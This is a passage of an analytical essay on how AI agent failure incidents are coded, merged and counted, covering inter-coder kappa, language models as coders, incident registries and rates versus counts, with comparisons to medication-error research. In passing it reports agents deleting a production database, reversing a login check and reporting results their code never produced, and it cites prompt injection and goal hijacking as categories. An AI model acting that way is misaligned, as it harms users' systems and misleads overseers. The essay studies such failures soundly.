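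Kumar and colleagues report no kappa because their reviewer could see the first labels and so did not code independently. Instead, they marked 113 of the 487 records as debatable on who or what took the consequential step. Of the records in which they judged that the agent had acted, 33% involved realised harm. Depending on how the debatable records are coded, that share could be as low as 27% or as high as 42%. This range is more useful than a kappa to someone who wants to quote the 33%, because it shows how far a dispute over the codes could move the figure. The range still depends on the team having recognised which records were debatable.

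### Twenty out of twenty

Bajaj came closest to testing agreement with an outsider. A machine learning engineer at Meta received the six definitions and 20 incident descriptions, with no examples or prior discussion, and chose the same class as Bajaj every time. However, Bajaj discloses that the engineer had written a related paper that Bajaj cites, so the engineer was not a complete outsider.

Twenty cases are also too few to show that coders almost never disagree. If these two coders disagreed on one incident in ten, they would still agree on every incident in a random sample of 20 about 12% of the time.

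A more serious concern is that both coders classified two incidents by their consequence rather than their mechanism. These incidents, which involved invented legal advice or citations, were among the four that the engineer identified as ambiguous. Bajaj describes the mechanism in both as a model's hallucination, which would put them in the class for model drift, and the consequence as legal liability, which belongs under safety and compliance. Anyone who used these codes to count failures that began with a model making something up would miss both incidents, even though kappa was perfect.

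The class for the mechanism also fits poorly. Its definition covers shifts in a model's output, which excludes a model that has always invented citations. Bajaj defends the choice of safety and compliance by citing a New York lawyer who in 2023 filed a brief with six cases that ChatGPT had made up. In this view, the real failure was that nobody checked the citations before using them. That may be right, but it is a judgment about what would have prevented the harm. A form with separate fields for cause, harm and preventability would have let the coders record all three without choosing between them.

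In the other two ambiguous cases, the coders did not choose a consequence over a mechanism. They classified a Waymo car's error in difficult lighting as an evaluation failure because the source attributed it to a gap in the company's test set. They classified a slowdown of Amazon's Alexa as an infrastructure failure, although the 11-day wait for a fix suggested poor monitoring.

Coders can agree and still be wrong, just as two nurses who both misread "6U" as 60 would agree on the wrong dose. Agreement can show that coders apply a rule the same way, but not that the rule or their reading of it is right. Testing this means comparing the codes with better evidence, such as a replay of the failure, or at least with the judgment of someone who did not do the coding. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) uses the second approach for educational data. Where human and model coders disagree, an independent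 expert judges their codes without knowing who produced which.

### The evidence coders see

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, show that agreement can depend strongly on what coders read. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, coded 10,000 ordinary ChatGPT conversations, not agent runs. The models judged whether each conversation contained a failure and, if so, whether the user had given any sign of noticing it.

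| What the two models read | Kappa | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The transcript | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| A short summary of signals | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Both | 0.77 | 0.91 |

The summary listed signals such as a frustrated user or an AI that accepted a correction. Three models, including the two coders, had tagged these signals in the transcripts, and the summary showed where they had agreed. Both coders worked from this list, so if all three models had missed a wrong answer, it would not be on the list and both coders would probably judge the conversation sound. Giving the coders the transcript as well lowered their agreement, presumably because it contained evidence that the summary left out.

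Potts and Sudhof chose the summary alone because they wanted to study broad patterns and so cared most about high agreement. That reasoning is doubtful, because scattered disagreements partly cancel out in a large total, whereas a mistake in the shared summary pushes both coders in the same direction. Their main finding, that users gave no sign of a problem in 79% of failures, may well be correct, but the kappa of 0.84 is not strong evidence for it.

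Giving a judge more evidence can also raise its agreement with people who saw everything. Fei and colleagues compared two automated judges with their experts. The first, a language model that read only the transcript of a run, had a kappa of 0.53 with the experts. The second, an agent that could also open the run's code, logs and data files, reached 0.75. It found 81% of the failures that the experts had marked, compared with 64% for the first judge. Access to the code plausibly helps, because a research agent may report a result that its own code never produced, and a judge can discover this only by looking at the code. But the second judge also had a detailed rubric and a program that sent weak analyses back for another attempt, so the extra files may not explain the whole improvement.

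People who code public incidents usually have much less information than either judge. Two coders who read only Amazon's statement on the Kiro outage would probably agree on user error, while two who read only the newspaper investigation might well agree that the agent was at fault. Each pair could have a high kappa, mostly because both coders read the same source. A study that reports agreement on public incidents should therefore state which documents each coder read.

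### Training coders and testing them again

Medication researchers have dealt with some of these problems by training coders before the coding starts. *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* describes how three pharmacists learned to classify prescribing errors in children. The team began with a classification from its own studies of adults, adapted it for children, and wrote detailed guidelines for reviewing patient records. The pharmacists practised on the same records and met to discuss every difference.

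The pharmacists then took a test. The most experienced pharmacist's codes were the standard, and the others had to match them before working alone. The lowest kappa was 0.77 for the type of error and 0.76 for its potential severity. After that, each pharmacist reviewed orders alone, and together they covered 35,260. When they took another test a year later, the lowest kappas were 0.95 for type and 1.0 for severity.

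The second test matters because the study compared error rates before the hospital introduced electronic prescribing with rates a year afterwards, and found a drop of 36%. If the pharmacists had become more lenient over time, some of that drop could have come from the coding. High agreement at both times makes it less likely that one pharmacist had drifted away from the others, but it cannot rule out that all three had drifted together. The team could have checked for this by mixing some records from the first year, unmarked, into the second year's work.

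The standard was also one senior pharmacist's judgment. Much as in *Conduct Under Pressure*, a trainee could score well by learning what the pharmacist would say. This is useful for a hospital that wants comparable counts, as long as the pharmacist is usually right. But a second hospital with a different senior pharmacist might train its coders equally well and still get different totals.

None of the teams that coded agent failures describes a retest like this. They arguably need it more, because both agents and categories change quickly. A coder who learned "agent compromise" from Microsoft's first list of failure modes would have to relearn which failures it covers now that goal hijacking has its own heading.

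### Can a language model replace a coder?

Using language models to code failures is attractive mainly because it saves time. Barke and colleagues report that their annotators needed 20 to 24 minutes per trace, or 62.5 hours for 170 failed runs. A company whose agents fail thousands of times a week cannot have people read every trace.

Some results are encouraging. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, asked a small language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to pick out the incidents relevant to each of two questions, one about injuries involving self-driving vehicles and the other about chatbots and self-harm. Several people did the same task on a sample.

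| Decision | Kappa between people | Kappa between model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles: does the incident match? | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Vehicles: right kind of subject? | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Vehicles: right kind of harmful event? | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Chatbots: does the incident match? | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Chatbots: right kind of subject? | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Chatbots: right kind of harmful event? | 0.87 | 0.83 |

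A model can agree with people better than they agree with one another if it makes fewer mistakes than they do. Suppose half the incidents truly match, each person is right 85% of the time, the model is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Kappa would then be 0.49 between two people and 0.63 between the model and a person.

When the decisions are scored separately, the model was much worse than people at recognising the right kind of harmful event for vehicles, which the overall figure doesn't show. The test was also small, with three human raters for one question and four for the other. Mengesha and colleagues ran the model only once, and they suspect that its answers had leaked because one rater agreed with it perfectly on the chatbot incidents. Above all, deciding whether an incident belongs in a search result is easier than deciding what caused it.

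*BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to coding causes. In that study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the failures in 1,821 agent runs across six tasks, including text games, household chores and web shopping. The two models' agreement on the kind of failure ranged from a kappa of 0.23 in BabyAI, a grid navigation game, to 0.64 in web shopping.

These figures cover only failures that both models marked as decisive and placed at roughly the same steps. A failure that only one model flagged does not lower kappa, so agreement on the complete coding task would be worse. Kappa is lowest for BabyAI and a set of text adventures. Huang and colleagues attribute this to more complex sets of categories, but those tasks have nine and six kinds of failure, while a science game with 15 has a kappa of 0.53. Vague boundaries between categories seem a more likely explanation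 than their number. Gemini 2.5 Flash also dates from 2025, and a pair of newer models might do better.

*Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) fits that explanation, though it is not about agents. It compared seven models with two people who coded descriptions of rituals for six kinds of synchronised behaviour. On all six, the models agreed with one another less than the people did. The models were most accurate on synchronised singing, on which the people had a kappa of 0.92, and generally did worse where the people also disagreed. If people cannot apply a category consistently, replacing them with models will probably not make the coding reliable.

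Models also can't easily predict which categories people will agree on. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, the models' ranking of 17 codes correlated at only 0.28 with how well people agreed on each code. With so few codes, chance could have made this figure too high or too low, but for now a team still has to test its categories on people to find out whether they work.

### A vote on 6,639 incidents

The largest test so far concerns security. OWASP has a separate top ten list of risks for applications built on language models. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, two of its leaders, Lambros and Wilson (2026), set out to compare the experts' ranking with real incidents. They had three models from 2024 and 2025 vote on which of 20 candidate risks each of 6,639 incidents belonged to. A human reviewer then checked samples.

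The accuracy of the labels varied widely between risks. Of the labels the reviewer checked, 93% were correct for prompt injection, but only 13% were correct for weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the numerical form in which many systems store text for retrieval. The incidents mislabeled as vector and embedding weaknesses often belonged under data poisoning. An average over all 20 risks would hide this variation, and a reader who took the count for vectors and embeddings at face value would be misled.

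Some incidents had no single right category. A deepfake video that spreads political lies is misinformation, but it is also a deliberate abuse of AI and possibly a way past a filter that reads only text. Lambros and Wilson found that people had trouble separating these three categories too. Their report is also inconsistent about incidents that fit no category. According to one passage, the models marked 2,394 of these as out of scope. According to another, the classifier never used that option, although about 38% of the reviewer's sample belonged there. Depending on which account is correct, the size of several categories could change considerably.

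The most relevant result for agents comes from a small sample. The team classified 46 incidents that a separate OWASP group had collected and labelled for agents, and the two sets of labels matched only 26% of the time. The list of categories was not designed for agents, so this is partly a test of the categories. Even so, the agreement is far below the kappas of 0.85 and above reported for some agent schemes.

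Overall accuracy can also look better than it would be in use. Zhu and colleagues used a language model to audit 14,400 simulated medical consultations, and checked it against the majority verdict of three experts on 400 cases. The model's kappa with that verdict was 0.73, and it detected 96.5% of the failures. But they had chosen 200 cases that the model had flagged and 200 that it had not. The experts' verdict showed that 48 of the flagged cases were false alarms and that the model had missed six failures (3%) among the 200 others.

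If the model flagged a rarer failure in 5% of consultations, with the same error rates, it would flag 50 in 1,000, of which 38 would be real. It would also miss 3% of the remaining 950, or about 28, so it would find 38 of 66 failures, or 58%. The 96.5% is correct for the sample, in which failures were common, but it is a poor guide to the share of rare failures a company would catch.

Medication reports would pose the same difficulties for a language model, as well as the problem of missing information. Boxley and colleagues found that the free text often does not distinguish a wrong strength from a wrong concentration. No model can supply a detail that the nurse left out, although it might guess one convincingly.

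### When models make the same mistake

A majority vote among three models reduces mistakes only if the models tend to make them on different incidents. Suppose each model is wrong on 20% of yes/no decisions. The majority will be wrong about 10% of the time if the models' mistakes are independent, but 20% of the time if all three are wrong on the same incidents. In the second case, kappa between the models will be 1.

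We should expect coders to share some mistakes, because models learn from much of the same text and coders of an incident often read the same news story. The labels that Lambros and Wilson checked suggest that this happens. Most of the incidents labelled "vectors and embeddings" did not belong in that category. Unless all three models disagreed on most of these incidents, at least two models must often have chosen the same wrong category. Models that made unrelated mistakes would rarely do so with 20 categories to choose from.

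Two copies of one model offer even less protection. In *Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline* (2026), two model agents looked for the effects of a drug in patients with a rare genetic disorder. Their kappa was 0.93 over 60,530 decisions. Both apparently ran on Claude Opus 4.6, so their agreement is closer to one coder doing the work twice than to two coders agreeing. The researchers counted an effect only if both agents found it, which is a good way to remove occasional slips but doesn't help when the model always misreads a phrase.

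Letting the models discuss their answers may not help. In the consultations that Zhu and colleagues audited, agents repeated their initial views in 98% of cases when they should have gone back to the evidence. In about 5% of cases, an incorrect consensus suppressed a correct minority view. Those agents were diagnosing patients, and coders with different instructions might behave better. But a team that asks models to talk until they agree should keep the codes each model gave before the discussion.

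A model may also share a blind spot with the agent whose failure it is coding. If an agent deletes a database because it misunderstands what a command does, a coder built on the same model could read the trace and miss the error. Potts and Sudhof had the advantage of coders far more capable than the 2023 and 2024 models in the conversations. They acknowledge that nobody has this advantage when monitoring the most capable current models.

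A human reviewer can catch mistakes that the models share only by checking cases where the models agree. In Huang and colleagues' study, an expert settled conflicts between the two models, so a mistake that both made could enter the dataset unchecked. The reviewer for Lambros and Wilson checked incidents at every level of agreement, including those that all three models had put in the same category. The reviewer also wrote down a label from the text alone before seeing the models' votes, which made it harder to accept a mistake just because all three models had made it.

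## What can be added up and compared?

A total is meaningful only if the records are coded correctly and the people who contribute them count the same kind of thing. People who contribute records of agent failures often count different kinds of things.

### Defects, events and victims

More than 170 apps went live with the same flaw after Lovable's agent reversed a login check. A developer could count this as one defect, since one repair to the agent might stop it recurring. A count of unsafe apps would exceed 170, and a count of their users would presumably be far higher.

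A developer planning repairs needs to know how many defects an agent has, while a regulator may need to know how many people it harmed. Adding one company's defects to another company's victims produces a useless total.

Medical researchers also have to choose whether to count events or patients. Klopotowska, Wierenga and colleagues (2013), in *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients*, reviewed the records of 250 patients in the Netherlands and found 118 adverse drug events in 62 of them. That is 47 events per 100 patients, but only 25 in every 100 patients had at least one. If two hospitals gave identical care but one published events and the other published patients, the one that published events would look almost twice as dangerous.

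With AI, it can also be hard to decide what counts as one incident. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, discuss a case in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The database lists this as one incident, although its editors could have listed each family separately. The incident's start date is also uncertain, because nobody knows exactly when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use.

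An agent with millions of users may repeat one failure thousands of times. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed recording such repeats as variants of a known incident if they involve the same causes, similar harm and the same system. Editors would not have to investigate every repeat in full, but they would need to know its cause, which public reports of agent failures often leave out. If two users of one agent lose their files, an editor may be unable to tell whether the same defect caused both losses. In 2026, Sidhu and colleagues still listed counting repeats as an open problem.

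### From 602 candidates to 487 records

Kumar and colleagues wrote rules for what a single record in their Agent Incident Registry may contain. They looked for candidates that shared an identifier, source or quotation, matched on company and date, or had similar titles. A curator checked each proposed match, and the team merged 115 of the 602 candidates into other records.

If a researcher disclosed a weakness in an agent's plugin, three news sites reported it, and criminals later used it to steal data from 500 companies, the registry would contain at most two records, one for the disclosure and one for the thefts.

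Real records vary just as much in size. One covers 11,908 credentials that still worked, and another covers the single database that Replit's agent deleted. Both count equally in every percentage.

The team kept a list of which candidates went into which record, so anyone who disagrees with a merge can undo it. This is useful because a wrong merge makes the total too low and a missed duplicate makes it too high.

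Duplicates can make a few cases look like a large trend. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, an apparent rise of nearly tenfold. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

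### What merging collections costs

Merging is harder when the collections use different categories. Taib and McIntosh (2010), in *On the integration and standardization of medication error data*, tried to combine the causes and contributing factors from 11 studies by translating each study's terms into NCC MERP's taxonomy. They could fit only 57% of the reported causes and factors, and left out the rest because they could not standardise the terms or found nothing similar in the taxonomy.

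Such a loss can also distort the remaining data. If the terms that didn't fit came mostly from studies that covered staffing and management, for example, the merged database would contain too few organisational causes. A reader who saw only the merged totals could easily conclude that such causes were rare.

Translating one set of terms into another is also expensive. The National Academies' *Patient Safety* (2004) warned that nobody could compare clinical trial data with data on drugs already on the market without a costly mapping of terms.

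AI researchers have begun to merge collections too. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) pooled 9,705 news articles from three collections that define "harm" and "incident" differently. This is defensible for building a taxonomy of responses to AI failures, which was the paper's purpose, because a response is worth listing wherever the report came from. The pooled articles would be a poor basis for percentages, though, because the definitions differ.

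Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, were stricter when they combined the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. They removed OECD entries in which no harm had occurred, matched records of the same event, and counted each harmful event or continuing episode once, treating any later lawsuits as part of it. This left 9,001 incidents, a total close to 9,705 but one of events rather than articles.

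About two-thirds of the 9,001 incidents came from the OECD's monitor alone, so the merged collection mostly reflects what that software finds in the news. Allmendinger and colleagues could compare only 1,901 of the incidents with the risks that companies had disclosed to American investors. Malicious use accounted for 43% of the full collection but 8% of this subset, largely because many reports of malicious use name no company. The 8% therefore describes the subset and would mislead a reader who applied it to AI incidents in general.

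### Crosswalks and new editions

A crosswalk is a table that maps the categories of one scheme onto those of another. It works well when several narrow categories fit into a broader one. For example, "dose omission" and "improper dose" in the council's taxonomy both belong under "incorrect dose" in the Common Formats, so a hospital can convert its totals by adding them. It can't split an "incorrect dose" total back into those two categories unless it kept the more detailed answers.

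Codes from one scheme for agent failures rarely translate directly into another's. Wang and colleagues' category "no timely intervention" describes a missing safeguard, while OWASP's top ten mostly describes how a failure came about. An incident coded "no timely intervention" could belong under several OWASP codes or none, so someone has to reread the report to recode it.

Kumar and colleagues needed written rules and five exceptions to map their registry onto OWASP's list. They gave the mapping a version number and recorded the reason for each code. They also marked 36 records as outside the list's scope instead of leaving them blank, so readers can tell these records from ones nobody checked. They use the mapping to find records, not to rank risks, and warn that a complete mapping does not prove the codes are right.

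A new edition of a scheme can make earlier and later figures incomparable, even if everybody adopts it. After NCC MERP broadened its harmful categories in 2001, a hospital's share of harmful errors could have risen simply because its staff applied the new definitions. But leaving a scheme unrevised also causes problems. Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a taxonomy of AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

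A team can compare counts made under two editions by coding a sample under both. Suppose it coded 200 failures as "agent compromise" under Microsoft's first list. It picks 50 of them at random, recodes them under the second list, and finds that 20 are goal hijackings. It can then estimate that about 80 of the 200 belong under the new heading, though with such a small sample the true number could plausibly be from about 55 to 105.

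### Why a count is not a rate

The number of failures on record depends on how much people use an agent, how often it fails, and how many of its failures somebody records:

recorded failures = uses × failures per use × share recorded

Suppose two companies each give an agent 100,000 tasks. The first agent fails 100 times, and staff record 50 of those failures. The second fails 200 times, but staff record only 20, so it appears safer even though it fails twice as often.

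In 2002 NCC MERP stated that using medication error rates to compare healthcare organisations is "of no value", because organisations differ in their culture, how they define an error, the patients they serve, and how they report and detect errors. The council also believes that no rate of medication errors is acceptable, so a hospital should not be satisfied with its own rate because its neighbour's is higher.

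According to Relias Media, the people behind MEDMARX, the national database of medication errors, had expected to start comparing hospitals at once. But they found that hospitals defined the types and causes of errors very differently, and they realised that staff who expect a reprimand for reporting an error will leave the records incomplete.

Rates also give hospitals an incentive to report fewer errors. *Why “Benchmarking” Error Rates Is NEVER a Good Measure of Performance*, a 2023 article from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, notes that the easiest way to improve an error rate "is to stop reporting". The institute would rather hospitals aim for more reports, especially of errors that staff caught in time. That should encourage staff to report, but a rise in reports could also mean that they are making more errors.

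The council's reasons apply at least as strongly to agents. Companies differ in what they ask agents to do, what they monitor and what they are willing to publish. In their filings to investors, companies reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues examined.

Public collections therefore depend heavily on journalists, who choose stories selectively. McGregor's *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) notes that incidents with more reports are typically more damaging or more sensational. Allmendinger and colleagues add that the databases over-represent incidents from large, English-speaking companies. Kumar and colleagues note that companies with mature disclosure programmes also become more visible, so a ranking by number of incidents would partly penalise companies for disclosing them.

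### The same patients, different totals

The way people look for errors can change the measured rate even when the patients are the same. In the Dutch study, a physician and a pharmacist each read all 250 patients' records and then discussed what they had found. Of the 118 adverse drug events, the physician had found 90 and the pharmacist 86. Only 43 were linked to the warning signs on a standard list, such as certain abnormal test results. A hospital that relied on that list would have reported about 17 events per 100 patients instead of 47.

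Klopotowska and colleagues then asked another physician and pharmacist to review 25 of the patients. Kappa between the two teams on whether an adverse drug event had occurred was only 0.24, and its 95% confidence interval included zero. Yet the teams found almost the same number of events, 37 and 36. Of the 44 different events they found between them, 29 were found by both teams and 15 by only one.

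The kappa of 0.24 somewhat overstates the disagreement, because the published figures imply that both teams found nothing in only about six cases. Still, anyone who checked only the totals would have thought the teams agreed almost perfectly. For events that both teams found, kappa was 0.85 on whether the harm was serious, so these reviewers graded harm much more consistently than they found it.

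Companies that use agents probably differ even more in how they look for failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. A company that counted only its monitors' alerts could therefore record far fewer incidents than one that also counted customers' complaints.

### What the registry's 24% means

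A generative AI system took the consequential step in 336 of the registry's records, and 81 of these (24%) involve realised harm. This does not mean that about one in four agent failures hurts somebody.

But the figure depends heavily on who published the records. One security research site supplied 75 of the 336, and none of those 75 involved realised harm. Without that site, the share of records involving realised harm is 31%. When Kumar and colleagues removed each of the ten largest sources in turn, the share ranged from 23% to 31%, and when they removed all ten, it rose to 40%. None of these figures is a corrected estimate of the risk from agents.

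An ordinary 95% confidence interval for the 24% runs from 20% to 29%. It is too narrow because it treats records from the same site as independent. Allowing for shared sources gives an interval from 15% to 38%, which still covers only uncertainty within the collection.

The same records also seem to show that autonomy is dangerous. The last column of the table gives the share of each group made up of disclosed weaknesses and research demonstrations.

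| Autonomy during the event | Records | Realised harm | Weaknesses and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 92% |
| Needs approval for consequential steps | 25 | 8% | 92% |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 24% | 69% |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 54% | 44% |

Disclosed weaknesses and demonstrations almost never involve realised harm, and they are much more common among the less autonomous systems. Kumar and colleagues therefore recalculated the shares for the full registry as if every group had the same mix of attacks, failures, weaknesses and demonstrations. The adjusted shares were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, in the order of the table, so most of the pattern disappeared. But some of these figures depend on groups of only one or two records, so they do not prove that autonomy is harmless either.

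### Separating harm from exposure

To calculate a rate, researchers need to know the exposure, the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred. Mengesha and colleagues borrow a method from epidemiology and estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods. In their main example, exposure is the number of conversations in which American users seek support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. Harm is the number of those conversations in which the chatbot encourages or fails to discourage either one.

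The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025, which together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Of those 12, six concerned individual people, three described safety tests, and three summarised wider problems. Two of the summaries accounted for nearly all the harms. The number of entries therefore rose sixfold while the number of harms rose at least 5,000-fold, and neither increase is a credible measure of what happened to users.

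Mengesha and colleagues instead used figures from OpenAI, which had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI had also reported how often its models respond well to difficult conversations of this kind. The researchers applied these figures to all chatbots and to the estimated number of American users.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
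|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure: conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harm: those with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

By these estimates, more conversations went badly in 2025, but any given conversation was less likely to. Mengesha and colleagues call this "mitigating". They use "escalating" when harm per exposure rises and exposure does not fall, "concentrating" when fewer people face a greater risk, and "receding" when neither figure is getting worse. After roughly allowing for uncertainty, they gave "mitigating" a probability of 59% and "escalating" 10%, with the remaining 32% unclassifiable.

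Separating harm from exposure is the right approach, but the harm estimate here is the exposure estimate multiplied by the share of bad responses. That share comes from OpenAI's evaluation of its own models, so the apparent improvement depends almost entirely on that evaluation and on the assumption that other companies' chatbots improved as much.

Exposure can also have more than one reasonable definition. Suppose the old and new versions of an agent each complete 100,000 tasks, but users give the new version more file management to do. The old version runs 1,000 delete commands, 10 of them wrong, and the new version runs 5,000, 20 of them wrong. Wrong deletions have doubled per task but fallen from 1% to 0.4% of delete commands. A customer might care more about the rate per task, while a developer testing a safeguard would probably look at the rate per command.

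Some failures have no usable measure of exposure. Mengesha and colleagues judged cyberattacks and deepfake scams unclassifiable, since attackers do not announce their attempts and failed attacks usually go unreported. Attempts to hijack agents probably have the same problem.

### How miscoding distorts a rare category

A company that knows its exposure exactly can still publish a misleading rate if its coders make mistakes. Suppose 2% of an agent's failures are severe. Coders catch 80% of the severe failures and wrongly mark 5% of the rest as severe. For 1,000 failures, this gives:

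- 20 severe failures, of which coders mark 16 as severe
- 980 other failures, of which coders mark 49 as severe

Coders marked 65 failures, or 6.5%, as severe, which is more than three times the true share. About three-quarters of those 65 were not severe.

The same mistakes can hide real progress. If the company halves the true share to 1%, the recorded share falls only from 6.5% to about 5.8%. The mistakes can also create false differences between companies. If a competitor's agent has the same failures as the company's agent had originally, but its coders wrongly mark only 2% of the non-severe ones, its recorded share is 3.6% instead of 6.5%, and its agent looks much safer.

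A team that knows how often its coders make each mistake can work backwards:

true share = (recorded share − rate of false marks) / (share caught − rate of false marks)

= (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02

But this requires very accurate error rates. If the team thought that coders wrongly marked 4% of the non-severe failures as severe, it would calculate a true share of 3.3%, compared with 0.7% if it thought they marked 6%.

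Checking every failure marked as severe is usually more practical. A second coder who reviewed those 65 records could correct most of the 49 mistakes. This would not find the four severe failures that the first coders missed, which are among the other 935 records. A random check of 200 of those would find fewer than one of the four on average.

### What coded reports can show

Coded reports are more useful for questions that a single well-documented case can answer. In one registry record, Copilot returned the contents of private code repositories from a cache, including secrets that still worked. A company can check whether its own code is exposed without knowing how often this happens. People looking for new hazards can also read the cases that fit no existing category. The registry has 113 records whose trigger the coders could classify only as "other".

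Codes also help people find similar cases. An engineer about to give an agent an access token can look up earlier incidents that involved credentials or inherited access and read how they happened. A wrongly coded record in the results wastes a few minutes but does not distort a published figure. Missed cases are a bigger problem, so searching neighbouring codes as well is worthwhile.

Test designers can use the registry to find out what their tests omit. InjecAgent, for example, tests only attacks. Kumar and colleagues mapped its cases onto the registry's 12 kinds of system and found that it covered only three: assistants for businesses (434 cases), agents that browse the web (434) and coding agents (186). No case involved a system of several agents or an agent's stored memory. To cover failures that occur without an attacker, designers would have to vary an agent's workload, permissions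 and opportunities to recover from mistakes, while adding no hostile text.

These gaps are real even if the registry is biased, because one documented failure is enough to show that a test leaves something out. The number of records is a poor guide to which gap to fill first, since a type of system may have many records just because researchers like to attack it. A test suite that covered every record could still miss failures that nobody has made public.
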